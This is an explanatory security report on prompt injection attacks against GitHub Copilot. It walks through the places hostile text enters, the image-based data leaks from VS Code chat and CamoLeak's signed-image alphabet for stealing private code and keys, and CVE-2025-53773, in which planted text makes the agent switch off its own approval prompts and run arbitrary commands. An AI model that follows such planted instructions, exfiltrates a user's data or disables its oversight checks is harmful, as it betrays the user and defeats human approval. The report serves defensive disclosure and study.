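# Prompt injection exploits against GitHub Copilot in editors and repositories

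## What Copilot reads, what it can do, and where injected text enters

GitHub Copilot is an AI programming assistant from GitHub, the code-hosting site that Microsoft owns. It began as autocomplete, suggesting the next lines while a programmer typed. It now also answers questions about code, edits files, runs commands and takes on whole tasks. Programmers use it in their editor, on GitHub's website and in a terminal. All of these features use large language models, and users can choose among models from several companies.

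Programmers on GitHub keep each project in a repository, which holds its files and their history. They discuss bugs and requests in issues, and propose changes in pull requests, which someone with write access can merge. On most public repositories, anyone with a free account can open an issue or pull request, so strangers write much of the text that Copilot reads. Prompt injection is text that a language model treats as an instruction although it does not come from the user or the developer. Since 2024, security researchers have shown repeatedly that such text can cause Copilot to act against the user's interests.

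### The forms Copilot takes

In Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's free code editor, users type questions and requests into a side panel called Copilot Chat. In Ask mode, the model answers questions about the code. In Plan mode, it researches the project with read-only tools and drafts a plan for the user to approve. In both modes, the model receives far more than the typed question. According to Microsoft (2026), its input typically includes the operating system, the full path of the working directory, workspace files that seem relevant, descriptions of the installed tools, the conversation so far and any instruction files in the repository.

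In Copilot's agent mode in VS Code, the model calls tools in a loop to edit files, run commands and fetch pages. Those commands run on the user's own computer unless the user has set up a container or a remote machine. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on Copilot and the rival editor Cursor, points out that such an agent may have the same privileges as the editor. That can give it access to anything the programmer can open, including other projects on the disk and saved access tokens.

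Copilot Chat also runs on github.com, where users can open it from any page and use it in the context of a repository, an issue or a pull request. It acts for the signed-in user and can draw on private repositories that user can access. GitHub's *Copilot Chat unlocks new repository management skills* (2025) announced that it could create and push files, start branches and merge pull requests on request. According to GitHub's *Copilot Chat brings richer context to pull requests* (2026), the chat now also pulls in pull request and repository context whenever the user asks about a diff, the line-by-line view of a change. Someone who asks for a summary of a stranger's pull request may therefore put the stranger's words and the repository's contents into the same prompt.

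The Copilot coding agent, which GitHub now calls the cloud agent, takes an assigned issue, works on it in the cloud and opens a pull request. It has much narrower permissions than the person who assigns the issue. According to GitHub's *Application card*, it can access only the repository where it is creating the pull request and can push to only a single branch, never directly to the default branch. It runs in a temporary environment behind a firewall and receives only the secrets, such as passwords and keys, that someone has added specifically for it.

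Copilot CLI does similar work in a terminal on the user's machine. By default, it can read files in and below the directory where the user started it, plus the system's temporary directory, and it asks before accessing other locations. It can also run shell commands, and GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* says that "a shell command can do anything your user account can do".

GitHub lists other products, including a code reviewer and a desktop app built on the CLI. The products are becoming less distinct. VS Code is moving its own agent sessions to the runtime that the CLI uses, and VS Code's *Choose an agent harness* gives February 2027 as the removal date for the older built-in runtime. The attacks on agent mode that researchers disclosed in 2025 predate this move.

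### The agent loop

A language model can only produce text, so other software has to open files and run tests for it. Kasper (2026), in *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, calls this software the harness. It assembles the model's input, provides a set of tools, and executes the model's tool calls.

GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* gives an example in which a user in agent mode has connected GitHub's MCP server, which can fetch issues. An MCP server is a program that offers an AI agent extra tools or data through the Model Context Protocol. The user pastes an issue's URL and asks what it contains.

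1. VS Code assembles the prompt. To the question it adds standing instructions for the model, relevant files from the open project, some information about the user and the files in use, and the definitions of all available tools.
2. The model responds with a tool call, which is a request that the surrounding software carry out an action. Here it asks for a tool named `get_issue`.
3. VS Code checks the request, runs the tool on the MCP server and gets back the text of the issue.
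4. VS Code adds that text to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again.
5. The model either requests another tool call, in which case the cycle repeats, or writes an answer for the user.

One message from the user can set off many such rounds, as the model searches, edits, runs tests and tries again. The harness limits the number of tool calls, and the user can cancel between rounds. Kasper describes how the harness rebuilds the prompt each round with all the tool results so far. It compresses earlier rounds into a summary only when the history grows too long. An issue fetched in the first round can therefore still be in the prompt when the model picks its fifth action, which may be a terminal command.

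The harness labels everything it sends. The request to GitHub's servers is in JSON, a structured data format, and each message in it has a role: `system` for the developers' standing instructions, `user` for what the person typed, `assistant` for the model's earlier output, and `tool` for whatever a tool returned. The text of the issue is under `tool`, separate from the user's question. This separation is lost on the server, where, GitHub explains, the software combines all these messages into a single text prompt because the model works on one continuous text. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) likewise writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens", the word fragments that a model processes.

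Willison coined the term prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as part of a database query. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the user's values to the database separately, so that the values never run as part of the query. A language model has no separate input for data. Copilot's prompts encourage the model to treat the user's request as the instruction and tool output as data, and training may reinforce this distinction, but neither enforces it. When GitHub tested agent mode in 2025, tool output could mislead GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models at the time, into doing something quite different from what the user had asked.

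### Where a stranger's text gets in

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads while working, such as a file, issue or web page. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's machine or account, only a place to write text that the victim's assistant will eventually read. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) presented an early taxonomy of these attacks and demonstrated them on real systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. Willison insists that jailbreaking is a different problem, in which a user talks a model into producing something it should refuse and no third party need be involved.

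For Copilot the places where an outsider can write include these:

- Issues, and the comments under them. The text reaches a model when someone asks chat about the issue or assigns it to the coding agent.
- Pull request titles and descriptions. Copilot code review, for instance, puts both into its prompt along with the changed code.
- README files and code comments, which arrive with any repository that the user clones.
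- File names. A folder listing is text like any other, and Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports that names alone can carry an injection.
- Instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`, which tell an agent how to work on a project. The model is supposed to follow these, so an attacker who controls one starts with an advantage.
- Web pages that the agent fetches.
- The output of MCP servers. The server can be entirely honest and still pass on hostile text, as GitHub's own does when it returns a stranger's issue.

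Liu and colleagues focused on instruction files, which developers often copy from public collections; the collection used in the study has more than 33,000 stars on GitHub. When they planted commands in such files and set the editors to run commands without asking, attacks succeeded 41% to 84% of the time, depending on the editor and model. These figures are little guide to the risk for a user who reads every approval prompt, though Liu and colleagues note that developers frequently turn the prompts off.

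The routes also differ in what the victim must do. A poisoned README or file name usually works only if a programmer downloads the attacker's project and opens it. An attacker can file an issue directly in the victim's own repository, where handling issues is part of the victim's job. The coding agent responds only to people with write access, so a stranger cannot start it, but a maintainer may still assign it an issue that a stranger wrote.

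Maintainers often cannot see instructions addressed to an AI in a bug report, because the instructions can be hidden in HTML comments. People write issues, pull requests and README files in Markdown, a simple markup language in which GitHub also accepts HTML comments. A browser does not display these comments, but they remain in the source text. When a maintainer hands the report to Copilot, a tool that fetches the source also passes the hidden text to the model.

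GitHub has closed part of this gap with a filter. Before the coding agent sees an issue or comment, the filter removes text inside HTML comments and characters that the website does not render. Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com* accurately describes this as a way to reduce the risk of prompt injection. The filter does not remove visible instructions, which an attacker could place far down a long issue or format as a log file. GitHub lists the filter among its controls for the coding agent but lists no equivalent for the CLI.

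### Approval prompts, settings files and Workspace Trust

The model may follow instructions from someone other than the user, so much depends on what the harness lets it do without asking. An approval prompt is a dialog that asks the user to allow a tool call before it runs, and GitHub describes it as the primary defence in VS Code against prompt injection. Installing an extension always brings up this dialog, for example, but reading a project file does not, because confirming every read would be tedious. This is a sensible trade for usability, but it means the model can both bring hostile text into the conversation and open a confidential file without a dialog appearing.

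VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes three permission levels. Manual, the default, applies built-in rules and the user's saved approvals. Common read-only terminal commands run immediately, while risky ones such as `rm`, which deletes files, need the user's approval. At the Assisted level, a language model checks each tool call, and the user decides on any it does not approve. Allow all lets every tool call run. In this report, "auto-approve" means any setting that lets tool calls run without approval prompts. Programmers often call it YOLO mode, and the CLI has a `--yolo` option.

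The prompts have gaps even at the manual level. VS Code has to parse a command to decide whether it is risky, and disguised commands can evade this check. Its documentation calls terminal auto-approval "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". According to VS Code, a user who approves a web fetch in a current Copilot session permits contact with the site but gets no separate chance to inspect the page before the model uses it. Saved approvals can also cover more than people expect. In GitHub's example, a CLI user who approves the deletion of one file and extends the approval to the rest of the session has allowed every later `rm` command too. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* warns that people who repeatedly approve commands pay less attention to what they are approving.

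Another control, Workspace Trust, applies before any agent starts. VS Code keeps a project's settings in a `.vscode` folder inside the project, so everyone who clones the repository gets them. Some settings contain paths to programs that the editor will run, and an `mcp.json` file in the same folder can name MCP servers to start. Without a safeguard, opening a hostile repository could be enough to run an attacker's code. VS Code therefore opens an unfamiliar folder in Restricted Mode, which disables agents and disables or limits the terminal, tasks, debugging, many extensions and some settings until the user declares the folder trusted. VS Code's *Workspace Trust* describes an exception for Codespaces, the cloud development environments that GitHub creates for repositories. VS Code trusts them automatically, which matters for one of the later attacks.

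Workspace Trust protects well against a malicious project that someone only wants to look at, but it is poorly suited to much of what goes wrong with agents. Anyone who wants an agent's help with a project has to trust the folder first, and that trust covers every file in it. Issues and web pages fetched later come from outside the folder, so the earlier decision has no bearing on them. Even so, the vendor told Tenable that Workspace Trust should mitigate the file-name problem and said it would not release a fix.

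Workspace Trust also doesn't help when the agent itself rewrites the settings of a trusted folder. *GitHub Copilot*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, reported such a case, CVE-2025-53773. Injected text made Copilot turn on auto-approve in the project's settings file. This made remote code execution possible, in which an attacker runs commands of their choice on someone else's machine.

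A CVE is a public identifier for a vulnerability, made up of a year and a serial number. It usually comes with a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10 based on factors such as whether the attack works over a network, whether the victim has to do something, and how much the attacker can then read or change. Researchers report flaws in VS Code to Microsoft's Security Response Center, and flaws in GitHub's own services to GitHub through the bug-bounty platform HackerOne. Copilot includes parts of both. Not every report leads to a CVE, because a company can fix its own servers without publishing one or decide that the behaviour is not a vulnerability.

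### The lethal trifecta

Whether an injection can steal anything depends on what else the assistant can access. Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta". An agent with all three can follow instructions in an attacker's text, read confidential data and send it out. An exfiltration channel is any route by which data can reach a place the attacker can read. Even displaying an image can create one. If a chat window loads images from the web, the model can write an image address that contains stolen data, and the window will send that data to the attacker's server when it requests the image.

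Copilot Chat in VS Code had this weakness in 2024. It had access to the user's code, some of which might come from strangers, and it rendered images. Willison (2024), in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, called it "yet another example of the same vulnerability" already found in ChatGPT, Google Bard and other chatbots. GitHub fixed it by no longer loading images from untrusted domains. CamoLeak, a 2025 attack on the chat at github.com, also used images to send data out. A single tool can also supply the whole combination. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues and private repositories, and it could open pull requests, which anyone can read if the repository is public.

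Vendors mostly respond as GitHub did in 2024, by closing the channel through which data leaks. The model remains just as open to injection, but attackers have one fewer way to get data out. Willison doubts that filtering out malicious text would work, because an instruction can be phrased in endless ways and a product that catches 95% of attacks would fail by the standards of web security. The coding agent's restrictions address the trifecta more directly, because confining the agent to one repository limits the private data it can reach and the firewall limits where it can send that data.

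The trifecta describes data theft. An attacker who wants to run commands needs only untrusted text and a tool that can either execute a command or write a file that other software will act on. CVE-2025-53773, for example, began with an edit to a settings file and required no private data.

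## Leaking chat and private code through images in Copilot Chat, 2024 and 2025

Two researchers used images to extract data from Copilot Chat. In February 2024, Johann Rehberger of the blog Embrace The Red reported that the chat panel in VS Code would send parts of a conversation to an outside server. In June 2025, Omer Mayraz of the security company Legit Security extracted private code from the chat on github.com, even though GitHub already blocked the simple form of the attack.

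### Rehberger's leak from the VS Code chat panel

In early 2024, the Copilot Chat extension used GPT-4, which wrote its answers in Markdown. The side panel displayed them as formatted text, links and images. A Markdown image consists of a caption and an address. To show the image, the program requests it from whatever server the address points to as soon as the answer appears, without a click from the user.

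The stolen data travels in the image address as a query parameter, a value after a question mark that websites normally use for search terms or page numbers. The attacker's server doesn't have to process the value or return an image, because the attacker can read the full address in the server's log.

The attack that Rehberger demonstrated had four steps:

1. The attacker writes instructions into a source file, for instance as a comment, and the victim opens the file in VS Code.
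2. The victim asks Copilot Chat to explain the file. The extension sends the file to the model along with the question and the earlier conversation.
3. The model follows the planted instructions. Its answer includes an image address on the attacker's server, with information from the conversation filled in as a query parameter.
4. The panel requests the image, and the attacker reads the data in the log.

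In a second demonstration, Rehberger put the instructions in a comment in the middle of a file, where someone skimming the first few lines would miss them. Both demonstrations leaked only data already in the model's prompt, so a programmer who had earlier pasted a password or a customer's name into the chat had much more to lose than someone who had just started a conversation. An approval prompt would not have prevented the leak, because the image loaded as part of displaying the answer, without a tool call.

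Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 February 2024. On 6 March the company confirmed that the flaw was valid and that it was already tracking it internally. He asked about a fix on 1 June, and the company confirmed one on 12 June, 108 days after his report. The repair may have come earlier, since the confirmation followed his inquiry. In *Cline*, a 2025 Embrace The Red post about another coding assistant, he wrote that Microsoft had "promptly fixed" the problem, which is generous if the repair took three and a half months.

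### From trusted domains to no remote images

Rehberger had to infer what the fix was, and it seemed to him that Copilot Chat no longer displayed Markdown images at all. Willison understood the fix as blocking only images from untrusted domains. It is hard for outside researchers to tell which is right, because a test image on their own server would fail to load either way.

Microsoft's May 2025 security advisory, *VS Code*, shows that the narrower rule was in force by then. Up to version 1.100.0, VS Code used the same list of trusted domains to control whether chat could display a remote image and whether the editor prompted the user before opening a link in the browser or letting chat fetch a web page.

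The list itself had a flaw. Its entries could contain wildcards, symbols that stand for any text, and VS Code mishandled these patterns, so a specially built address could wrongly count as trusted. An attacker who had injected instructions could then get the model to fetch that address without asking the user to confirm. Microsoft described this danger only for fetching. The same list governed images, so a similar address might also have got an attacker's image past the check, but Microsoft reported no such attack. FreeBSD (2025), an operating-system project that tracks flaws in the software it distributes, lists the problem as CVE-2025-21264 and dates its discovery to 13 May 2025.

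Microsoft repaired the pattern matching, reviewed every use of the list, and concluded that chat needed stricter rules than opening links in a browser. Since version 1.100.1, chat has not displayed images from remote addresses, and the fetch tool asks the user about each address once per session unless they have chosen to auto-approve it. In 2024, Rehberger had recommended that Microsoft not render images or links at all, or use an allowlist of domains if it had to render them. VS Code used an allowlist first, then stopped rendering remote images in chat nearly fifteen months after he reported the leak.

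Other makers of coding tools have made the same mistake. Rehberger found the image leak in Cline, an AI coding agent with more than two million downloads. Because Cline could read files by itself, the leak extended to secrets stored on the user's disk. He noted that requiring approval for file reads would limit what an attacker could bring into the conversation, but would not protect secrets already there. Cline's developers had not fixed the problem when he published his findings, more than 90 days after he reported it. The Eclipse Foundation's *[Eclipse Theia] Data Exfiltration via Markdown Image Rendering in AI Chat* describes the same leak in Theia, an open-source platform for building code editors. In version 1.71.0, Theia's developers responded by disabling AI features in projects the user has not marked as trusted. This stops the documented attack, but the chat's safety depends on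 how well the user judges a whole project, whereas VS Code's change applies in trusted projects too.

### A hidden comment in a pull request

Mayraz's attack, which he named CamoLeak, targeted the version of Copilot Chat built into github.com. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how he first put a visible instruction for Copilot in the description of an ordinary pull request, and Copilot followed it. He then hid the instruction in an HTML comment, and Copilot still followed it. The repository's owner received the usual pull request notification, which did not show the comment.

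Copilot Chat evidently had no filter for hidden comments in June 2025, because Mayraz's comment reached the model. A filter now removes hidden comments from an issue before the issue reaches the coding agent.

So far Mayraz had manipulated only his own chat. He then signed in as a different user, opened the same pull request and asked Copilot to explain it, and the hidden instruction worked again. A stranger could therefore write the comment and wait for a maintainer to ask Copilot about the pull request. Mayraz first used this to make Copilot suggest that the other user install a malicious software package.

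Mayraz then targeted private code, which the chat could reach because it works with the signed-in user's permissions. His attacking account never had access to the victim's repositories. The victim's own Copilot opened them in response to a request from the victim's session, so GitHub's permission checks allowed it. Copilot acted as what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that uses one person's authority to carry out another's instructions.

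Mayraz still had to get the private code out of the victim's chat window, and he first tried a link. In the hidden instructions, he told the model to read a private repository, encode the contents in base16 and append the result to the link's address. Base16 replaces each byte with two characters from 0 to 9 and a to f, so "hi" becomes 6869, and text with spaces and line breaks can fit in a web address. When the victim clicked the link, the browser sent the data to Mayraz's server. An image would load without a click, as in Rehberger's attack, but github.com would not load images from an outside server.

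### Content Security Policy and the Camo proxy

The obstacle was GitHub's Content Security Policy (CSP). A website can send the browser a CSP with a page, listing where the page may load scripts, images, fonts and other material from. The browser refuses to load anything from elsewhere. GitHub (2016) called the policy its "single most effective mitigation" against content injection, a type of bug that lets attackers insert their own markup into someone else's page.

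GitHub had worried about images in particular. GitHub (2017) described hiring the security firm Cure53 to find out what an attacker could still do on github.com after gaining the ability to place markup in another user's page. One answer was to send data to a third party through image requests, since many websites restrict scripts tightly but accept images from almost anywhere. GitHub restricted its image sources as well. Prompt injection in a chat window gives an attacker much the same ability. By the time of CamoLeak, GitHub had blocked direct image requests to third parties for about eight years.

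GitHub still has to show images from other sites, because programmers often put them in README files. It does this through Camo, a proxy server that fetches images for the browser. When GitHub processes a Markdown file, it replaces each external image address with one on its own domain. The browser then requests the image from Camo, which gets it from the original site. The CSP permits this because the browser never contacts the original site.

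An unrestricted proxy would have undone the policy. An attacker could have written a Camo address that contained stolen data, and Camo would have passed the data on to the attacker's server while fetching the picture. GitHub therefore adds a signature to each Camo address, using a method called HMAC. It takes the original image address *u* and a secret key *k* that only GitHub holds, and computes a short code:

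*s* = HMAC(*k*, *u*)

When a browser requests the picture, Camo checks that the signature *s* matches *u*. Changing even one character of *u* requires a different signature, which nobody can compute without the key. Copilot doesn't have the key, so if it read a password and put it in an image address, the address would lack a valid signature and Camo would refuse to fetch the picture.

A valid signature proves only that GitHub once processed that address, which it does for anyone. A person can commit a README, or submit Markdown through GitHub's API and get it back with every outside image address converted and signed. The signature doesn't restrict where someone later uses the address or the order in which a page loads several signed images.

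### Spelling a message with signed images

Mayraz could not sign an address containing a secret he had not yet seen, so he prepared signed addresses for individual characters. He set up a server that answered every request with a transparent one-pixel image. He chose a different image address on that server for each letter and symbol he might need, had GitHub convert them all, and put the resulting table of signed addresses in the hidden comment. His instructions presented the task as a harmless game and had the model write out the stolen text as a row of images from the table.

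The model conveyed the victim's data through which images it chose and the order in which it placed them. None of the image addresses contained any of that data.

Suppose the text to send is the word "banana". The table needs entries for three letters, and the model writes six images:

| Image in the answer | Signed address the model uses | Letters the attacker has so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the one for b | b |
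| 2 | the one for a | ba |
| 3 | the one for n | ban |
| 4 | the one for a | bana |
| 5 | the one for n | banan |
| 6 | the one for a | banana |

The browser requests all six images from Camo, which the CSP allows because Camo is on GitHub's domain. Camo finds a valid signature each time and fetches the pixel from the attacker's server, which logs one letter per request. The victim can't see the images because they are transparent.

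Caching could drop repeated letters from the log. Browsers and proxies keep copies of images they have already fetched, so a page spelling "banana" might request the images for "a" and "n" only once each, and the log would show "ban". To prevent this, Mayraz had the model add a new random number to the end of each Camo address, which made every request look new. The images still loaded, so the signature evidently did not cover the added number.

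This method sent data more slowly than Rehberger's, which could fit a whole phrase into a single request. With a table of 64 symbols, each image carries six bits. A 40-character key takes 40 images, and a 1,000-character bug report takes 1,000. The model also has to copy each long signed address exactly, because Camo rejects a damaged one and that character is lost. Mayraz published no error rate. His video of the full attack lasts about four minutes. The method is far more practical for short, valuable text such as a key than for a large codebase.

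### What the demonstration took, and GitHub's fix

In the main demonstration, Mayraz stole the description of a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that has no fix yet, from an issue in a private project. Companies keep such issues private because attackers could use them to break into the software before its users can protect themselves.

He also had Copilot search the victim's entire codebase for the term "AWS_KEY" and send him what it found. AWS is Amazon's cloud-computing service, and its keys let programs sign in to a customer's account. Copilot searched with the victim's access, so the attacker didn't need to know which file held the secret, or even whether there was one. Rehberger's 2024 demonstration had depended on what the victim had said to the chat or opened beside it, so CamoLeak was considerably more serious, even with its narrower channel.

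Mayraz reported the flaw through HackerOne, and GitHub told him that it had fixed the flaw as of 14 August 2025. Legit Security published the details on 8 October and gave the vulnerability a CVSS score of 9.6. It did not publish the individual ratings behind the score, so outsiders cannot check how it treated the attack's main condition, that the victim had to ask Copilot about the pull request.

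According to Legit Security, GitHub fixed the flaw by disabling image rendering in Copilot Chat completely. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* reports that GitHub disallowed the use of Camo to leak sensitive user information. That wording is consistent with turning all images off, but it would also fit a smaller change that left other images working. Legit Security's account deserves more weight because the company dealt with GitHub directly and is specific about what changed.

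Some later coverage attaches the wrong CVE to the case. VPNCentral's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories*, for example, calls it CVE-2025-59145. MITRE's official entry for that identifier, *color-name@2.0.1 contains malware after npm account takeover* (2025), has a score of 8.8 and concerns an unrelated attack on color-name, a small JavaScript package. On 8 September 2025, after a phishing attack on the account that published the package, someone released a version with malware meant to redirect cryptocurrency payments. GitHub had fixed CamoLeak more than three weeks earlier. Legit Security gives no CVE for its finding. There may well be none, since GitHub could fix its own website without users having to do anything.

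Mayraz demonstrated the flaw by reading private code from a repository that belonged to Legit Security, and neither his account nor SecurityWeek's mentions a real victim. VPNCentral's headline is also wrong to say that hackers exploited the flaw. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, likewise treats the case as having caused harm.

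### The injection that remained

Before he turned to the CSP, Mayraz had shown that he could influence another user's answers, insert Markdown of his choice, and use the victim's permissions. GitHub's fix removed images from the Markdown he could insert. Copilot still needed the user's permissions to work, and a misleading recommendation can do damage without an image. A fair objection is that GitHub addressed only the last step of the attack.

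GitHub does not appear to have answered this objection about CamoLeak directly, but its bug-bounty rules for Copilot address it in general terms. GitHub writes that it knows about indirect prompt injection, including "invisible" instructions in issues and pull request descriptions. It pays nothing for a report that only shows untrusted text influencing Copilot's output. A report may qualify if the injection has a concrete security effect, such as exposing data across repositories or taking an action without the confirmation it normally requires. By that standard, CamoLeak's theft of private code counts as a vulnerability, but the malicious package suggestion alone does not.

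GitHub had good reason to focus on images, because it can turn them off with certainty but cannot do the same for injection itself. Rehberger had already recommended closing the image channel in 2024. However, this approach only protects against channels someone has thought of. GitHub had thought harder about images than most companies and had a strict Content Security Policy and a signed proxy, but Mayraz used the proxy to get past the policy.

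Links are the obvious remaining channel for leaks, and GitHub has addressed them at some point too. Vulners' *GitHub*, a vulnerability database's summary of a report made to GitHub through HackerOne, describes source code and data leaking from Copilot through prompt injection. It attributes the flaw to insecure handling of output in Copilot's client interfaces. GitHub responded by restricting Copilot to displaying images from trusted domains and adding a warning when a user follows a link. The summary is undated and does not identify the report as Rehberger's or Mayraz's. The image rule would not have stopped CamoLeak, whose images all came from GitHub's own domain. The link warning does address Mayraz's first method, which required the victim to click, but it only helps users who are suspicious of a link that Copilot has just recommended.

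Users of the chat on github.com can also see more of what Copilot is doing than Mayraz's test victim could. GitHub's *Showing tool calls and other improvements to Copilot Chat on the web* (2026) announced in February that the chat now displays details of its tool calls as it works. A maintainer who asks for an explanation of a pull request and sees Copilot searching an unrelated private repository has reason to be alarmed. But the display doesn't block the search, and by the time someone notices the search, the data is already in the conversation.

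### Whether images have come back

Copilot Chat handles more images in 2026 than it did in 2024, but most of them come from the user. GitHub's *Copilot vision is generally available* (2026) announced in July that people on every Copilot plan can attach pictures and PDFs to their questions in VS Code and on github.com. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.114* (2026) added video previews to the viewer for chat attachments. An attached picture might bring planted text into a prompt, but displaying it does not make the program contact a server chosen by the model, as the 2024 and 2025 leaks required.

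Neither GitHub nor Microsoft has announced a return of remote images in Copilot's answers. The last known change in VS Code is the May 2025 decision to stop showing them. The same update removed the trusted-domains list from chat features. According to VS Code's current documentation, the web-fetch tool in the older agent runtime now uses that list, but for fetching pages rather than showing images.

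The situation on github.com is less certain because Copilot Chat there also gained previews of HTML files. GitHub's *Improved attachments and larger context in Copilot Chat in public preview* (2025) announced them in June 2025, the month in which Mayraz found CamoLeak. The previews could load outside resources, including images and JavaScript libraries. It is unclear whether GitHub's August fix changed them, or which servers they can now contact.

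## Editing VS Code settings to switch off approval: CVE-2025-53773

The image attacks could read a victim's data but could not change anything on the victim's computer. In June 2025, Rehberger found that text planted in a project could make Copilot's agent mode in VS Code turn off its own approval prompts and then run any command the attacker chose. Two other researchers found the flaw independently, and Microsoft assigned it CVE-2025-53773.

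### How a project file came to control approval

Agent mode reached the stable version of VS Code in the March 2025 release. According to the release notes, *March 2025 (version 1.99)* (2025), users had to approve tools and terminal commands because of the risks. They could save a tool approval for a session, a project or the whole application, but could not yet save approvals for terminal commands. The same release introduced an experimental setting, `chat.tools.autoApprove`, that automatically approved every tool call. The VS Code team warned that users who turned it on would have no chance to cancel a destructive action.

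Rehberger, writing on Embrace The Red, found the experimental setting in ordinary installations of VS Code on Windows, macOS and Linux. The attack turned the setting on, so users who had never enabled it were also exposed.

VS Code accepted the auto-approve setting from the project's `.vscode/settings.json` as well as the user's own settings file, so anyone or anything able to write to the project could decide which actions Copilot took without the user's approval.

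Rehberger noticed that in agent mode, Copilot created and changed files in the workspace, the folder open in the editor, without the user's approval. It wrote the changes straight to disk instead of holding them in memory for the user to review first. The user got "keep" and "undo" buttons, but as GitHub explains, the files had already changed by the time these appeared, so "keep" did nothing. GitHub describes this as intentional, because the agent changes several files step by step.

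This design is reasonable for source code, because a bad line usually does nothing until someone runs the program, which gives the user time to undo it. But VS Code reloads its settings files as soon as they change on disk, so an edit to the settings took effect before the user could undo it.

### From planted text to a command

Rehberger's attack proceeded as follows:

1. The attacker plants instructions in something Copilot will read. Rehberger used a source file because it was easiest to test with, but a web page, a GitHub issue or the output of an MCP server could carry them too.
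2. The developer asks Copilot about the file in agent mode. The harness puts the file's text into the prompt, and the model follows the planted instructions.
3. The model requests an edit that adds the auto-approve setting to `.vscode/settings.json`. If the project has no such file or folder, Copilot creates it. No approval prompt appears, because edits inside the workspace do not need one.
4. VS Code applies the setting at once.
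5. The model requests a terminal command, and the harness runs it without asking. The planted text can include different commands for different operating systems, with a condition telling the model which to use.

A single message from the developer can trigger the whole sequence. The edit appears in the chat panel. Undoing it would restore the approval prompts for the next command but would not reverse what the first command did.

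Security engineers use the term privilege escalation when a program or person with limited rights obtains rights that nobody meant to grant. A textbook case is an ordinary account on a shared computer that can make itself an administrator by editing the file that lists them. Copilot was in a similar position. VS Code let it edit project files freely but made it ask before running commands, and a project file could turn off that requirement. Copilot could therefore run any command without approval if it edited that file first.

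The approval system missed this because it classified tool calls mainly by the tool used. It treated terminal commands as risky but not workspace edits, and an edit to `settings.json` used the same tool as an edit to a stylesheet.

The command ran with all the rights of the developer's account, so the attacker needed no additional rights from the operating system, and Copilot gained none.

Rehberger described the same weakness in Amp, another coding agent, a few days before he published the Copilot attack. *The Summer of Johann*, Willison's roundup of Rehberger's August 2025 posts, also treats the Copilot case as one of several in which injected text makes an agent edit a configuration file. Rehberger considers this a common design flaw that developers should catch during threat modelling, when they work out how someone might attack a product.

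### What the researchers demonstrated

Rehberger recorded the attack opening the calculator on both Windows and macOS. Security researchers traditionally use the calculator as a harmless stand-in for malicious software. He then showed that the access was real by having Copilot download malware and connect the machine to a command-and-control server, from which an attacker can send further orders to infected computers. He calls a machine taken over this way a "ZombAI". He also had Copilot switch VS Code to a red colour scheme, which showed that injected text could change more than the approval setting.

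Markus Vervier of the security company Persistent Security found the same flaw. Persistent Security's *Part III* describes a demonstration that began with a small, otherwise clean software project whose README contained a hidden instruction. The user downloaded the project, opened Copilot and typed "Review this code". Copilot read the README along with the code, changed the settings and opened the calculator. The request, an ordinary one for an unfamiliar project, did not mention the README.

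The main demonstration used Claude Sonnet 4, the model that GitHub's tester judged the best trained to resist such attacks. Persistent Security also reports success with GPT-4.1, Gemini and other models, so switching models would have been a poor defence. It reports success, too, with instructions disguised by translation into several languages.

Neither Rehberger nor Persistent Security published a success rate, so it is hard to say how often the attack would have worked on a real victim. Persistent Security printed only a simplified instruction, said the real one needed more persuasion, and offered it on request. The simplified example names a different auto-approve setting from Rehberger's. His is the one to rely on because it appears in VS Code's release notes.

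Persistent Security adds that unauthorised configuration changes could work in edit mode, and potentially in Ask mode. The claim about edit mode is plausible because the model could change files there. It could not run terminal commands, but an altered setting would still have been on disk when the user switched to agent mode. The company offers no demonstration for Ask mode.

Anyone who reads the file can see an ordinary comment, so Rehberger also tried instructions written in invisible text. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some characters that editors don't display but a model still receives. The invisible instructions worked several times, but he says they are often "very unreliable". Models commonly refused them, some models were not vulnerable to them, and VS Code typically displayed a warning about the characters. In 2025 an attacker would probably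 have done better with a visible comment deep inside a long file.

### Could the attack have spread by itself?

Both researchers warned that the attack could spread from one developer to another. Rehberger called it a virus and Persistent Security called it a worm, but they had different mechanisms in mind.

In Rehberger's version, once the attacker's malware is running on a developer's machine, it looks for other projects there, writes the malicious instructions into their files and pushes the changes to the shared repositories. Persistent Security's version uses Copilot itself to spread the instructions. The planted text is a prompt that makes Copilot insert the same instruction, as a comment, into every file it processes from then on.

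To spread, Rehberger's version needs an infected machine whose developer can write to other repositories, and the changes have to reach a branch that other people use. Many teams require a second person to review changes first, and the reviewer might notice the injected text. Rehberger mentions force-pushing, which overwrites the history on the server, but repositories can forbid it. Another developer then has to download the change, open the project in VS Code and ask agent mode something that leads it to read the infected file. The model has to follow the injected instructions, and the process has to repeat on the new machine.

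The version in which the model copies the text is more fragile. The model has to reproduce the instruction accurately every time, since a garbled copy may not work. The attack also depends on developers overlooking the same strange comment in file after file.

Both researchers demonstrated the first stage, in which planted text causes code to run on one machine. Persistent Security also published a video in which an injection in a git submodule, a repository nested inside another, copied itself into the main repository. This was the closest either came to self-replication, but it did not spread the attack from one developer to another. The company promised a proof of concept for self-replicating prompts "in coming days". Rehberger described how someone could build a virus but did not report building one.

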